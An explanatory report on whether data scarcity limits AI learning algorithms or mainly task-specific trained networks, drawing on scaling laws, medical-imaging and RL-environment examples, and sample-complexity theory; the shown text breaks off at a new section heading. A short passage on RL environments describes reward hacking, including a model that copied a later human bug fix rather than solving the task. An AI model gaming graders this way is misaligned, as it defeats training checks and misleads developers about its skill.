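# Does data scarcity hold back AI algorithms, or mainly networks trained for particular tasks?

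## What is the difference between improving a trained network and improving the algorithm that trains it?

In machine learning, a program acquires a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most such programs today are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers can make one network better at its job, usually by training it on more or better examples. Researchers can also improve the learning algorithm, the whole procedure that turns data into a trained network. It consists of an architecture (how the network's layers connect), a loss function (the formula that scores the network's errors), an optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights to reduce those errors) and a training schedule. Many jobs have little data, and people who study AI progress disagree about whether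 that shortage slows the search for better algorithms or mainly limits the networks trained for those jobs.

### A network that reads X-rays

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a frontal chest X-ray and outputs the probability of pneumonia. The system is old by current standards but simple enough to describe in full. Its architecture is a 121-layer DenseNet, a design for images. The loss function penalises the network for putting low probability on the right answer and weights the rarer pneumonia images more heavily. The optimiser is Adam, a standard method, with its standard settings. The network trains on batches of 16 images. The step size starts at 0.001 and falls tenfold whenever the error on a separate set of images stops improving. These choices make up nearly all of the learning algorithm, and almost nothing in it is specific to lungs.

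What is specific to lungs in CheXNet comes from the data. The group trained it on 98,637 images from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. Whatever CheXNet has learned about pneumonia is stored in the weights that this training run produced.

The group then extended the system from pneumonia to 14 chest conditions. They gave the last layer 14 outputs, changed the loss function to match, and trained again on a new split of the same collection. The resulting network beat the best published results on all 14. The training method carried over with small changes, but the network's weights came from a new training run. This is a mild test of the method, since the images were the same.

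Journalists generally call any trained system an "algorithm", and Rajpurkar and colleagues use the word for CheXNet, their own network. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses the term more strictly. He defines a classifier as a function that assigns an example to one of K classes, and a learning algorithm as a function that takes a set of labelled examples and outputs a classifier. If A is the algorithm and R the training set, the trained classifier is A(R), and one can improve it by changing R or A.

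Dietterich uses two products to show why the difference matters. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells collects cells, pays an expert to label them, trains a classifier and ships it. Only the accuracy of that one classifier matters. A company that sells an email program with a junk filter ships the learning algorithm itself, because the filter keeps learning from the messages each user flags. The company therefore has to choose an algorithm that will do well on mail nobody has received yet.

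### Training, testing and comparing

Training is the use of data that most people have in mind, and it usually takes the most. Testing takes much less. A network can partly memorise its training examples, so an honest measure of its skill needs held-out data, which the network never saw in training. For CheXNet this was 420 images, under half a percent of the number used for training, each labelled by four radiologists. On the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found, CheXNet reached 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084. So 420 images were enough to detect a difference, though only just. (A further 6,351 images, the validation set, did a job in between: the group used them to decide when to cut the step size and which version of the weights to keep.)

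Comparing two learning algorithms is a separate statistical problem. Suppose algorithm A produces a better X-ray network than algorithm B. The win may belong to A, or it may be luck: another sample of training images, or other random starting weights, could have reversed it. Dietterich therefore defines a tie between algorithms as

Pr[A(R) misclassifies x] = Pr[B(R) misclassifies x],

where the probability runs over random draws of both the test example x and the training set R. For a finished network only x varies. He lists four sources of variation that a fair comparison has to handle: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm, and mislabelled examples. Dealing with the training data and the internal randomness means running each algorithm several times.

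Those repeated runs take computing time, but they need not require much new data. An experimenter can use the same 98,637 X-rays to train a network with algorithm A and then with algorithm B, and can divide them differently each time. But a comparison on chest X-rays shows only which algorithm is better for chest X-rays. Dietterich calls the question of which of two algorithms will do better in new domains "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning", and answering it takes data sets from several domains. The search for a generally better algorithm may therefore need only a modest amount of data, but a good deal of variety in it.

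### The stages of training

Few networks now start from random weights. CheXNet started from the weights of a network that had already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This first stage, called pre-training, trains a network on a large and general body of data in the hope that much of what it learns will be useful later. A language model pre-trains by predicting the next token (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word) across a vast stock of writing. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person takes in about 200 million growing up.

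Fine-tuning continues a network's training on a smaller set of data closer to its task. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, trained a network to find pneumonia in children. They pre-trained it on 224,316 X-rays of adults, fine-tuned it on 4,172 X-rays of children, and tested it on two other paediatric sets from the World Health Organization. The adult X-rays outnumbered the children's X-rays used for fine-tuning by more than fifty to one. Fine-tuning a language model often uses expert trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a skilled person doing a task.

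In reinforcement learning (RL), a network learns from practice and a score instead of worked examples. The network acts in an environment, a simulated task with automatic marking, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a journalist's account of the current dispute, compares these environments to video games that a model can replay enormous numbers of times. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours of training, learned this way. Patel describes RL for language models as a kind of data generation, in which the model attempts a task hundreds or thousands of times, a checker picks out the good attempts, and the model trains on those. Somebody must build the task and a reliable checker, and the model must already succeed occasionally, or there will be no good attempts to train on.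 Patel says this is why developers still need large numbers of human demonstrations.

These stages also show that the line between algorithm and network is not perfectly sharp. CheXNet's recipe included the ImageNet weights, which were themselves produced by training on a great many photographs. In a footnote to an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson calls in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from its input while its weights stay fixed, an in-between case. He imagines future networks whose weights would implement a learning algorithm and whose temporary internal activity would hold the newly learned skill. If the best learning algorithms turn out to be of that sort, finding one will mean training a large network, and it will be less accurate to describe an algorithm as a short recipe tested on a fixed pool of data.

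### More data, better data, data of a new kind

"Not enough data" can describe three different shortages. Davidson distinguishes them in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) and credits the breakdown to the AI researcher Herbie Bradley. This report adds the X-ray examples in the table.

| Shortage | What is missing | Davidson's example | For an X-ray network |
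| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | More data of a kind already held | More Wikipedia text | More frontal X-rays from the same hospital |
| Quality | Better examples of the same skills | Expert step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems | Labels from radiologists in place of labels extracted by software |
| Coverage | Data on skills the set does not yet show | How to operate machines in a factory | Side views of the chest |

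A more efficient algorithm directly addresses a shortage of data, since it gets more out of each example. It may also help somewhat with data quality, if it copes better with noisy labels. But it can't fix gaps in coverage. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view, and their collection held only frontal images. If a diagnosis depends on something that only the side view shows, no optimiser can recover it from the frontal one.

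Improving the data is also different from improving the algorithm, but the usual measure of progress combines the two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as a fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. People commonly call this "algorithmic progress", which Epoch's Anson Ho considers a bit of a misnomer. Fast progress on this measure therefore does not by itself show that learning algorithms have improved quickly.

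### The thesis and its parts

Davidson's essay, published in September 2026, contains the boldest version of the view that data scarcity limits networks but leaves algorithms mostly unaffected. It concerns a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised loop in which AI systems speed up AI software research faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of computers. Davidson argues that anyone who expects this loop to stall for lack of data about the world outside the data centre is confusing trained networks, which generalise badly, with learning algorithms, which generalise very well. For example, a network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the procedure that mastered chess also mastered Go, and the human way of learning, which evolved on the savannah, also works for string theory. Researchers could therefore keep reusing data from the tasks they have until they found an algorithm that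 learns from as few examples as a person does. They could then apply it to jobs for which they previously had no data, and each job would need only a modest amount. Davidson adds the condition that the algorithm should not look highly specialised to the domain it came from.

The point about networks is the easier one to accept, and medical imaging suggests that their skills are even narrower than chess and Go imply. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. It scored 0.76 on held-out images from its own data set, measured by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, covering a partly overlapping period. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep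 learning model to detect pneumonia*, found uneven results across three hospital systems. In each study, skill did not carry over reliably even though the disease and type of image stayed the same.

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy centre GovAI, takes the contrary view. He argues that for most tasks of interest the relevant data does not exist, so learning more from each example would not help. He also argues that researchers shut in a data centre could not tell which of two learning algorithms was better without testing them on real and varied problems. He draws on Bradley, who objects to treating AI companies as if they could improve without anything from outside. Patel agrees in part, because he thinks better data has driven most recent progress, but he leaves open whether automated researchers could find a more efficient way to learn.

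Much of this disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. Davidson's conclusion requires all four claims below, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

1. *Finding a better algorithm takes little data.* The case for this is that experiments can share data. Reed's doubt about judging algorithms without real problems is aimed here, and it concerns the variety of the test problems more than the number of examples.

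2. *The algorithm works outside the domain where researchers found it.* Davidson's favourite example, besides AlphaZero, is the Transformer, an architecture that its inventors developed for text and that now also handles images, audio and robot control.

3. *The algorithm then cuts the data that each new task requires.* This does not follow from transfer. The Transformer has spread to many domains and is hungry for data in all of them; Davidson himself describes today's algorithms as very data hungry. A large cut would need a gain in sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill, and Patel is not sure that training has gained much of it in recent years. Even a large gain needs some data to work on, which is Reed's point about tasks with none.

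4. *Whoever does the research does not run short of data either.* With human researchers this hardly comes up, because they arrive already educated. An AI system that does research is itself a trained network, though, and anything that limits trained networks limits it too. Davidson grants that data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research: there is plenty of computer code to learn from, and far less that demonstrates good judgement about which experiment to run next.

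## Why does a trained network need so much data for each task?

The best-measured relation between data and skill comes from language models. Developers grade these models by their loss, which in pre-training is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the losses. A formula of this kind is a scaling law. This one goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model that the group then built to test it:

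L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the network's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The group estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited network size and data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from having a finite network, and it shrinks as N grows. The third term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.

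Training takes so much data because the exponents are small. Halving the third term requires multiplying D by 2^(1/0.28), which is about 12, and the next halving requires another factor of 12. The true factor is probably a bit lower. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. With their corrected exponents, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, halving the term takes just under seven times as much data. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which E is 1.82 and the size and data terms are about 0.08 each.

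The formula describes an average over general text. A skill that appears in one document in a million hardly moves that average, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how many examples a particular job requires. It is more useful for checking the popular explanation that people need less data than machines because people have bigger networks.

### Would a larger network need less data?

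The human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about twenty times larger. Larger networks learn more from each token, so perhaps making them ten or a hundred times larger would let them learn from data as efficiently as people do.

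The Chinchilla formula limits how much adding parameters can reduce the data a model needs. For a compute-optimal model, the limit is how far the data could shrink, given unlimited parameters, before the loss gets worse. A model is compute-optimal when its developer has split a fixed computing budget between size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss.

1. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so at a fixed budget more parameters mean fewer tokens. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best split: a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b.
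2. The size term is therefore b/a = 0.82 times the data term, and the two together are 1.82 times the data term.
3. Unlimited parameters remove the size term. The loss stays where it was if the data term grows to 1.82 times its old value.
4. The data term varies as 1/D^0.28, so D can fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

Patel's answer is a "factor of ~10". A model twenty times larger, the size he attributes to the brain, would reduce the data needed by a factor of 4.5, about half of that.

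The Chinchilla formula treats model size and data as independent, and *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that its predictions drift when one is large and the other small. The formula may therefore fit badly at the extreme used in this calculation. *Skaling* corrects the error by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a power k before adding E. This k doesn't affect the calculation, because the loss stays the same exactly when the sum does. Only the exponents on size and data matter, and the ones in *Skaling* give no larger a saving.

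| Fit | a | b | Data saved with unlimited parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, 404 runs by another group | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The assumption that the model starts out compute-optimal matters more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the cost of training. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts Meta's Llama 3 70B at ten times the optimal ratio. Such a model has more to gain from size. With the published exponents, unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs by a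 factor of about 34. That is much more than Patel allows, but far less than the human advantage, which he puts at a factor of thousands to millions.

He concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". That seems right. Every row of the table describes the same kind of learner, a transformer predicting the next token. A learner with different exponents would have a different ceiling, but we can't tell from the formula whether such a learner is easy to find.

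### How fair is the comparison with people?

Patel's figure of 200 million tokens by adulthood comes from assuming that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words per waking hour. He counts each word as one token, which makes little difference at this scale. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million words by college age. A frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, about 50,000 to a million times Patel's figure.

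The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 3.7 for a model with unlimited parameters but only 200 million training tokens. A model with that loss is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 42 equally likely options, compared with seven for Chinchilla. The exact figure is unreliable because the smallest runs used to fit the formula had 5 billion tokens, but such a model would clearly be much worse at language than an educated adult.

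Critics have called the comparison unfair for several reasons. The oldest is that evolution did the pre-training, so a newborn starts with the benefit of billions of years of data. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes (three billion base pairs at two bits each come to less than one), of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks evolution found something more like good settings and loss functions, and that the brain's equivalent of weights still has to come from experience. His argument rules out babies inheriting a trained network, but they could still inherit a very good learning algorithm, and his own account implies that they do.

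A second objection is that people take in far more than words. Patel estimates that all the senses together would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which still leaves a large gap. But the comparison depends heavily on the unit. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as about 30 tokens, which makes 18 years of waking vision about 11 billion tokens, thousands of times less than a training set of 40 trillion tokens of text. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. Over the same 18 years, that is roughly six times as many bits as the training set takes up on a disk.

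Patel's better reply, which avoids units, is that blind people miss most of this stream and are no less intelligent for it. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That claim is weaker, because signed conversation is also language and he gives no count. Still, blindness is hard to reconcile with a theory that explains human learning by the volume of sensory data.

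The strongest objection is that many comparisons set a network that starts from random weights against an adult who picks up a new skill in a day but brings decades of earlier learning to it. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such earlier learning helps in one small game. When they redrew the game so that its ladders, monsters and keys were no longer recognizable, the time players needed rose from under two minutes to more than twenty.

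The fair comparison is then between an educated person and a pre-trained network, and the network does better on that comparison. Through in-context learning, a large language model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or a new programming library after reading its manual once. People who expect current methods to be enough argue that most of the gap disappears after correcting for differences in starting point, senses and size, and that known techniques can close the rest by using more computation.

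Patel answers by comparing what a person and a model need to learn one more skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, he says, while a model that has already read most of the internet still needs something comparable for each skill. He gives no measurements. A company may also buy a thousand examples because it wants a model that fails one time in a thousand, even though it would tolerate one failure in ten from a trainee. But developers are paying a great deal for such data, and they would have little reason to if models could already do the work of competent lawyers and accountants through in-context learning.

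### How developers make data for a task

A developer that wants a model to do a certain kind of office work first hires people who can do it. Patel points to job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two firms that recruit such experts. The firms want specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write template market research. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Some produce expert trajectories, explaining their reasoning as they work. Others write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer when there is no single right one.

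The newer product is the RL environment. In January 2026, Barber and Denain published a Q&A about this trade in Epoch AI's newsletter, based on input from 18 people who work in it. Each task pairs a prompt that sets a goal with a grader that scores the result. The environment may be a snapshot of a software project with some failing tests, where the task is to make them pass. It may also be a copy of a spreadsheet program, where one task might be to build a table of revenue by region. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks.

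A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One said a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Each task is therefore useful only for a while, and the developer has to keep buying harder ones as the model improves.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a network makes 64 attempts at a task in a single training run, at 500,000 tokens each, for a total of 32 million tokens. That is about a sixth of all the language that Patel's person meets before adulthood. At $15 per million tokens, it costs $480, or $2,400 if the task is reused in five runs. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in showing that computation costs even more. The $15 also looks more like what a customer would pay than what a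 developer would spend. Even at a third of that price, these attempts would cost about as much as many of the tasks do.

Making the graders reliable is slow work. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In one coding environment, a model could look up a later version of the project, in which a human programmer had already fixed the bug. The people Barber and Denain spoke to found experts fairly easy to hire but hard to supervise, and they named quality control as the main limit on growth. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for frontier developers, told Transformer that experts are scarce in his field. His company trains models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, and few people are very good at writing such instructions. He said that rushing the work will "just produce slop".

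### What the data cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though a very complex software task can cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like the messaging program Slack costs about $300,000. Buyers pay four to five times as much for an exclusive sale as for one that lets the seller supply competitors. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

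In September 2025 Anthropic was reportedly discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to the same source. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between half a million and five million tasks, not counting the cost of their environments. For comparison, the source gives a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Later in 2026 Transformer described AI companies' spending on outside data as billions of dollars a year, and on computation as tens of billions. It also reported guesses that about a fifth of computation goes into generating data, which would narrow the difference.

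Companies have also begun to buy records of real work. According to highload.tech's *Data-брокери на руїнах стартапів*, an April 2026 article relaying Forbes reporting, a firm that winds up failed start-ups arranged about 100 sales of company archives in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each. Buyers pay most for records that link an assigned task to the code that completed it, and for archives from finance and medicine. They want to see how people set problems, make mistakes and correct them, which finished documents rarely show.

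These sums are evidence that networks need data for each task, since companies wouldn't pay them otherwise. They are also small compared with spending on chips, so companies could spend much more. It is less clear that more spending would help much when the limit is supervision or a small number of specialists.

### The stock of public text

Pre-training draws on a much larger pool of data, but that pool grows slowly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in June 2024 that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure leaves out low-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times. They gave an 80% chance that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date depends a lot on how developers train their models. It would be 2027 at five times the compute-optimal ratio of data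 to parameters, and 2025 at a hundred times.

The group has pushed this forecast back before. In 2022 it expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Its estimate of the stock grew after carefully filtered web pages proved as good as books and papers, and models proved able to train on the same text several times with little loss. Restrictions on access may now shrink the supply. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites now block AI companies' crawlers, without naming the survey, and that Reddit sells access to its discussions for about $60 million a year.

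Demand for training data grows much faster than the supply. In April 2024 Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor (*Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*) that the data on the internet grows by about 7% a year and the data used in training by 200%. At those rates, a stock ten times larger than the biggest training set lasts a little over two years. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best amount of data rises with roughly the square root of computation, so a hundredfold increase in computation calls for only ten times the text. But the amount of human writing can't plausibly grow fast enough to meet even this slower increase.

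When the text runs out, developers can keep enlarging the network while training it on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve the network as much as an increase of up to about a hundredfold in ordinary, compute-optimal training, after which progress levels off. The limit is the performance a network with unlimited parameters could reach on that text. Matching it with compute-optimal training would take roughly 8.5 times more text and 50 times the computation.

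Running out of public text would slow general improvement, but it has little to do with most of the tasks in the previous section. The web holds many finished securities filings but very few records of lawyers drafting them. Another 300 trillion tokens of the same kind of text would add few such records.

### Driving and robots

For office work, a developer can copy the software and let the model practise at high speed, but cars and robots have to collect much of their experience in real time.

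A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel reckons that, even counting the previous 16 years of physical experience, this is at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Some of the difference comes from hardware. The driving network has to run on a computer in the car, so it is far smaller than a frontier language model, and under the Chinchilla formula a model with fewer parameters needs more training data to reach the same loss. Driving firms also aim for fewer crashes than human drivers have, which nobody expects of a learner after 20 hours.

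How quickly data can be collected is a separate problem from how much is needed. Transformer cites a case study in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving with AlphaZero. Both learn from practice, but AlphaZero needed only hours to learn chess, while self-driving has taken decades, because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly each round of practice can happen. Simulators now supply a good part of the practice, but engineers still have to test on real roads to find the simulators' errors.

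Robotics has the same problem, without a large fleet of customers to help. Patel notes that a person can learn within hours to operate a robot arm by remote control and do useful work with it. The arm is evidently capable of the work but lacks a network that can direct it. By his account, developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and these aren't enough for complex, open-ended tasks. Each hour of demonstration takes an hour of a person's time and an hour on a machine, so a million hours would take 500 operators a year of full-time work. There is no equivalent of the web for robot movements, so developers can't start with a huge free collection and buy only the rest.

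### Can one example be enough?

Some results from 2025 seem to contradict this. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single maths problem, which it attempted many thousands of times. Its score on a test of 500 competition problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems gave the same score.

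Ye, Huang and colleagues, in *LIMO*, fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on 817 carefully chosen problems with worked solutions. The model solved 57.1% of the problems in a hard American school competition. An earlier model fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many examples had solved 6.5%.

The examples may have taught the networks a new skill, or only brought out one they had already learned in pre-training. Little data really suffices only in the first case. One way to tell which happened is to give the same examples to a network with weaker pre-training. When Ye and colleagues did this with an older Qwen model of similar size, it solved only about 10% of the competition problems. They conclude that a few examples work when pre-training has already covered the field thoroughly.

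Another way is to remove the information from the training signal. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with RL and rewarded it at random. Its score on the same 500-problem test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 26.0 points after training on a single correctly marked problem and 29.1 after training on a full set of them. Random rewards contain no mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities the network already had. The gains from random rewards mostly disappeared in models from other families, Llama and OLMo.

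Much of what the model learned from the single problem was also basic. Wang and colleagues report that 29 of the 37.6 points it gained came from correcting the format of its answers, for example by presenting the final answer where the marking program could find it. The remaining 8.6 points are a real gain from one problem, but the model's developers had already pre-trained it on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text.

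A user benefits equally whether one example teaches a network a skill or brings out one it already has, but the difference matters for jobs that the pre-training data never covered. All these experiments used school and competition mathematics, which is abundant on the web, so they can't show that a few examples would teach a network to operate the factory machines in Davidson's example of missing coverage.

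## How much data does it take to find a better algorithm?

A laboratory can compare a thousand learning algorithms on one task by training a network with each, measuring every network's error rate on the same held-out examples, and keeping the best. Because it reuses the examples, it doesn't need a thousand times as much test data as it would for one algorithm. It can use probability theory to calculate how many examples it needs.

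### Testing many candidates on the same examples

Suppose the laboratory draws n held-out examples at random and counts the share that a network gets wrong. This measured error rate will differ a little from the true one, which is the rate over all the examples the network could meet. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray, gives

Pr[measured rate is off by more than e] ≤ 2·exp(−2ne²).

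With K networks, the chance that at least one measurement is off by more than e is at most K times as large. Setting 2K·exp(−2ne²) equal to d, the chance of failure that the laboratory will accept, and solving for n gives

n = ln(2K/d) / (2e²).

The table uses e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, so every measured rate is within one percentage point of its true value with 95% probability.

| Candidates (K) | Held-out examples (n) |
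| --- | --- |
| 1 | 18,000 |
| 1,000 | 53,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 88,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 122,000 |

The number of test examples needed grows only with the logarithm of K because the chance of a misleading measurement falls exponentially as the test set grows. Another 11,500 examples cut that chance tenfold, enough to allow for ten times as many candidates. The laboratory can then pick the network with the lowest measured rate, which will be at most two points worse than the best of the K.

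Increasing precision requires many more additional examples than testing more candidates does. Halving e requires four times as many examples, and measuring 1,000 candidates to within a tenth of a point takes 5.3 million. With a test set as small as CheXNet's 420 images, even a single network's error rate is guaranteed only to within 6.6 points. In practice, a comparison between two networks can be more precise than this, because both are tested on the same examples and those on which they agree cancel out. If the networks disagree on 5% of examples, about 2,000 examples are enough to make a one-point difference twice its standard error.

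The bound covers only test data. Each algorithm also needs training data, although all the candidates can train on the same set. That set has to be about as large as the one the chosen algorithm will eventually train on, since the algorithm that works best with ten thousand examples may not work best with ten million. Anyone looking for an algorithm that learns from little data can therefore use small training sets. For example, 10 billion tokens can be divided into 50 separate sets of 200 million, which is Patel's estimate of how much language a person encounters before adulthood.

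The formula applies to K finished networks, so it doesn't account for chance differences between training runs, which Dietterich's repeated runs address. It also doesn't cover other kinds of data or larger scales. An algorithm that wins on chest X-rays with small networks may not win on other data or with large networks.

### Choosing an algorithm from sample problems

Many algorithms have a parameter that can take any value in a range, which makes K infinite and the formula above useless. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2016) works out how much data it takes to choose among infinitely many algorithms. It assumes a family of algorithms, an unknown distribution of problems, and a score between 0 and H for each algorithm on each problem, where lower is better. Someone draws sample problems from the distribution, runs the algorithms on them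 and picks the one with the lowest average score.

Their result replaces ln K with a quantity called the pseudo-dimension, D. Given m problems, each with a threshold cost, an algorithm's cost can be above or below the threshold on each problem, so there are 2^m possible patterns. D is the largest m for which the algorithms in the family can produce every pattern for some choice of problems and thresholds. Up to a constant factor, (H/e)²·(D + ln(1/d)) sample problems are enough to find an algorithm whose average cost is within e of the best in the family.

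One example is the knapsack problem, in which you choose items to pack into a bag of limited size so that their total value is as high as possible. A quick method ranks the items by value/size^r and packs them in that order as long as they fit. With r = 0 it ranks them by value alone, and with r = 1 by value per unit of size. The best r depends on the kind of problem.

The parameter r can take infinitely many values, but most of them lead to the same result. As r increases, any two items change places in the ranking at most once. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, so the ranking changes at most 4,950 times, and between changes the method packs exactly the same items. On m problems the family therefore has at most about 4,950m different behaviours. Producing every pattern would require 2^m behaviours, which is impossible once m is much above 16. With 10,000 items the limit rises only to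 about 30.

In *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, Balcan, DeBlasio and colleagues (2021) showed that this argument applies to any algorithm whose performance on each problem, plotted against its settings, breaks into simple pieces. The data required then grows only with the logarithm of the number of boundaries between pieces. Their examples include programs that line up biological sequences, where the settings are the penalties for gaps and mismatches.

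Neither paper bounds the choice of a complete training procedure for a deep network. In this theory, a sample is a whole problem, which for a learning algorithm means a job with its own training and test examples. If a laboratory wants an algorithm that does well on average across jobs, n in the first formula is the number of jobs. To estimate the average scores of 1,000 candidate algorithms to within ten points, it would need about 530 jobs drawn at random from the kind it cares about. That number is a worst-case guarantee, and a large difference between algorithms would show up with fewer jobs. But adding more examples from one job can't make up for having too few jobs.

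### Wearing out a test set

The bound for K candidates assumes that researchers fixed the candidates before looking at the held-out data. In practice, they look at the scores, change the algorithm and test again, so each new candidate depends a little on the test set. After enough rounds, they may have an algorithm that suits the peculiarities of those test examples. This is called adaptive overfitting.

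*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant could do this on purpose without learning anything. On a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the contestant submits 1,000 sets of random answers, sees each score, and reverses every set that scored below half. Each set is now slightly better than chance on this test. A majority vote of all 1,000 would score about 60% on it, but still only 50% on new questions. For 1,000 candidates fixed in advance, the formula guarantees that a test of this size will be accurate to within 2.3 points.

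The Ladder mechanism addresses this by showing a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by at least a set margin s. Otherwise, the contestant sees the old best score again. The best score can then improve at most 1/s times, so k submissions can produce only about k^(1/s) different histories of feedback. Substituting that number for K and s for e gives a test set of roughly ln(k)/(2s³) examples. Halving the margin requires eight times as much data instead of four, but the amount required still grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

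Most research fields use no such protection, so adaptive overfitting could have spoiled years of published results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had happened with image classifiers, which researchers had been comparing on the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs for most of a decade. They built a new test set of 10,000 photographs from the same website as the originals, following the original selection and labelling procedure as closely as possible, and ran more than 60 existing models on it.

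Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs. The models' ranking stayed almost the same, and each point of improvement on the old photographs corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. If adaptive overfitting had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost much of their lead, since their designers had the longest history of scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they chose photographs whose labels more people had agreed on, most of the fall disappeared.

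So the old test set gave the wrong absolute accuracy but a nearly correct ranking, and a search for better algorithms depends mostly on the ranking. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) suggests one reason the ranking held up. Image classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer chances for a lucky result than testing a thousand independent guesses. An automated search that tries more unusual candidates might lose some of this protection.

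### A contest on one fixed text

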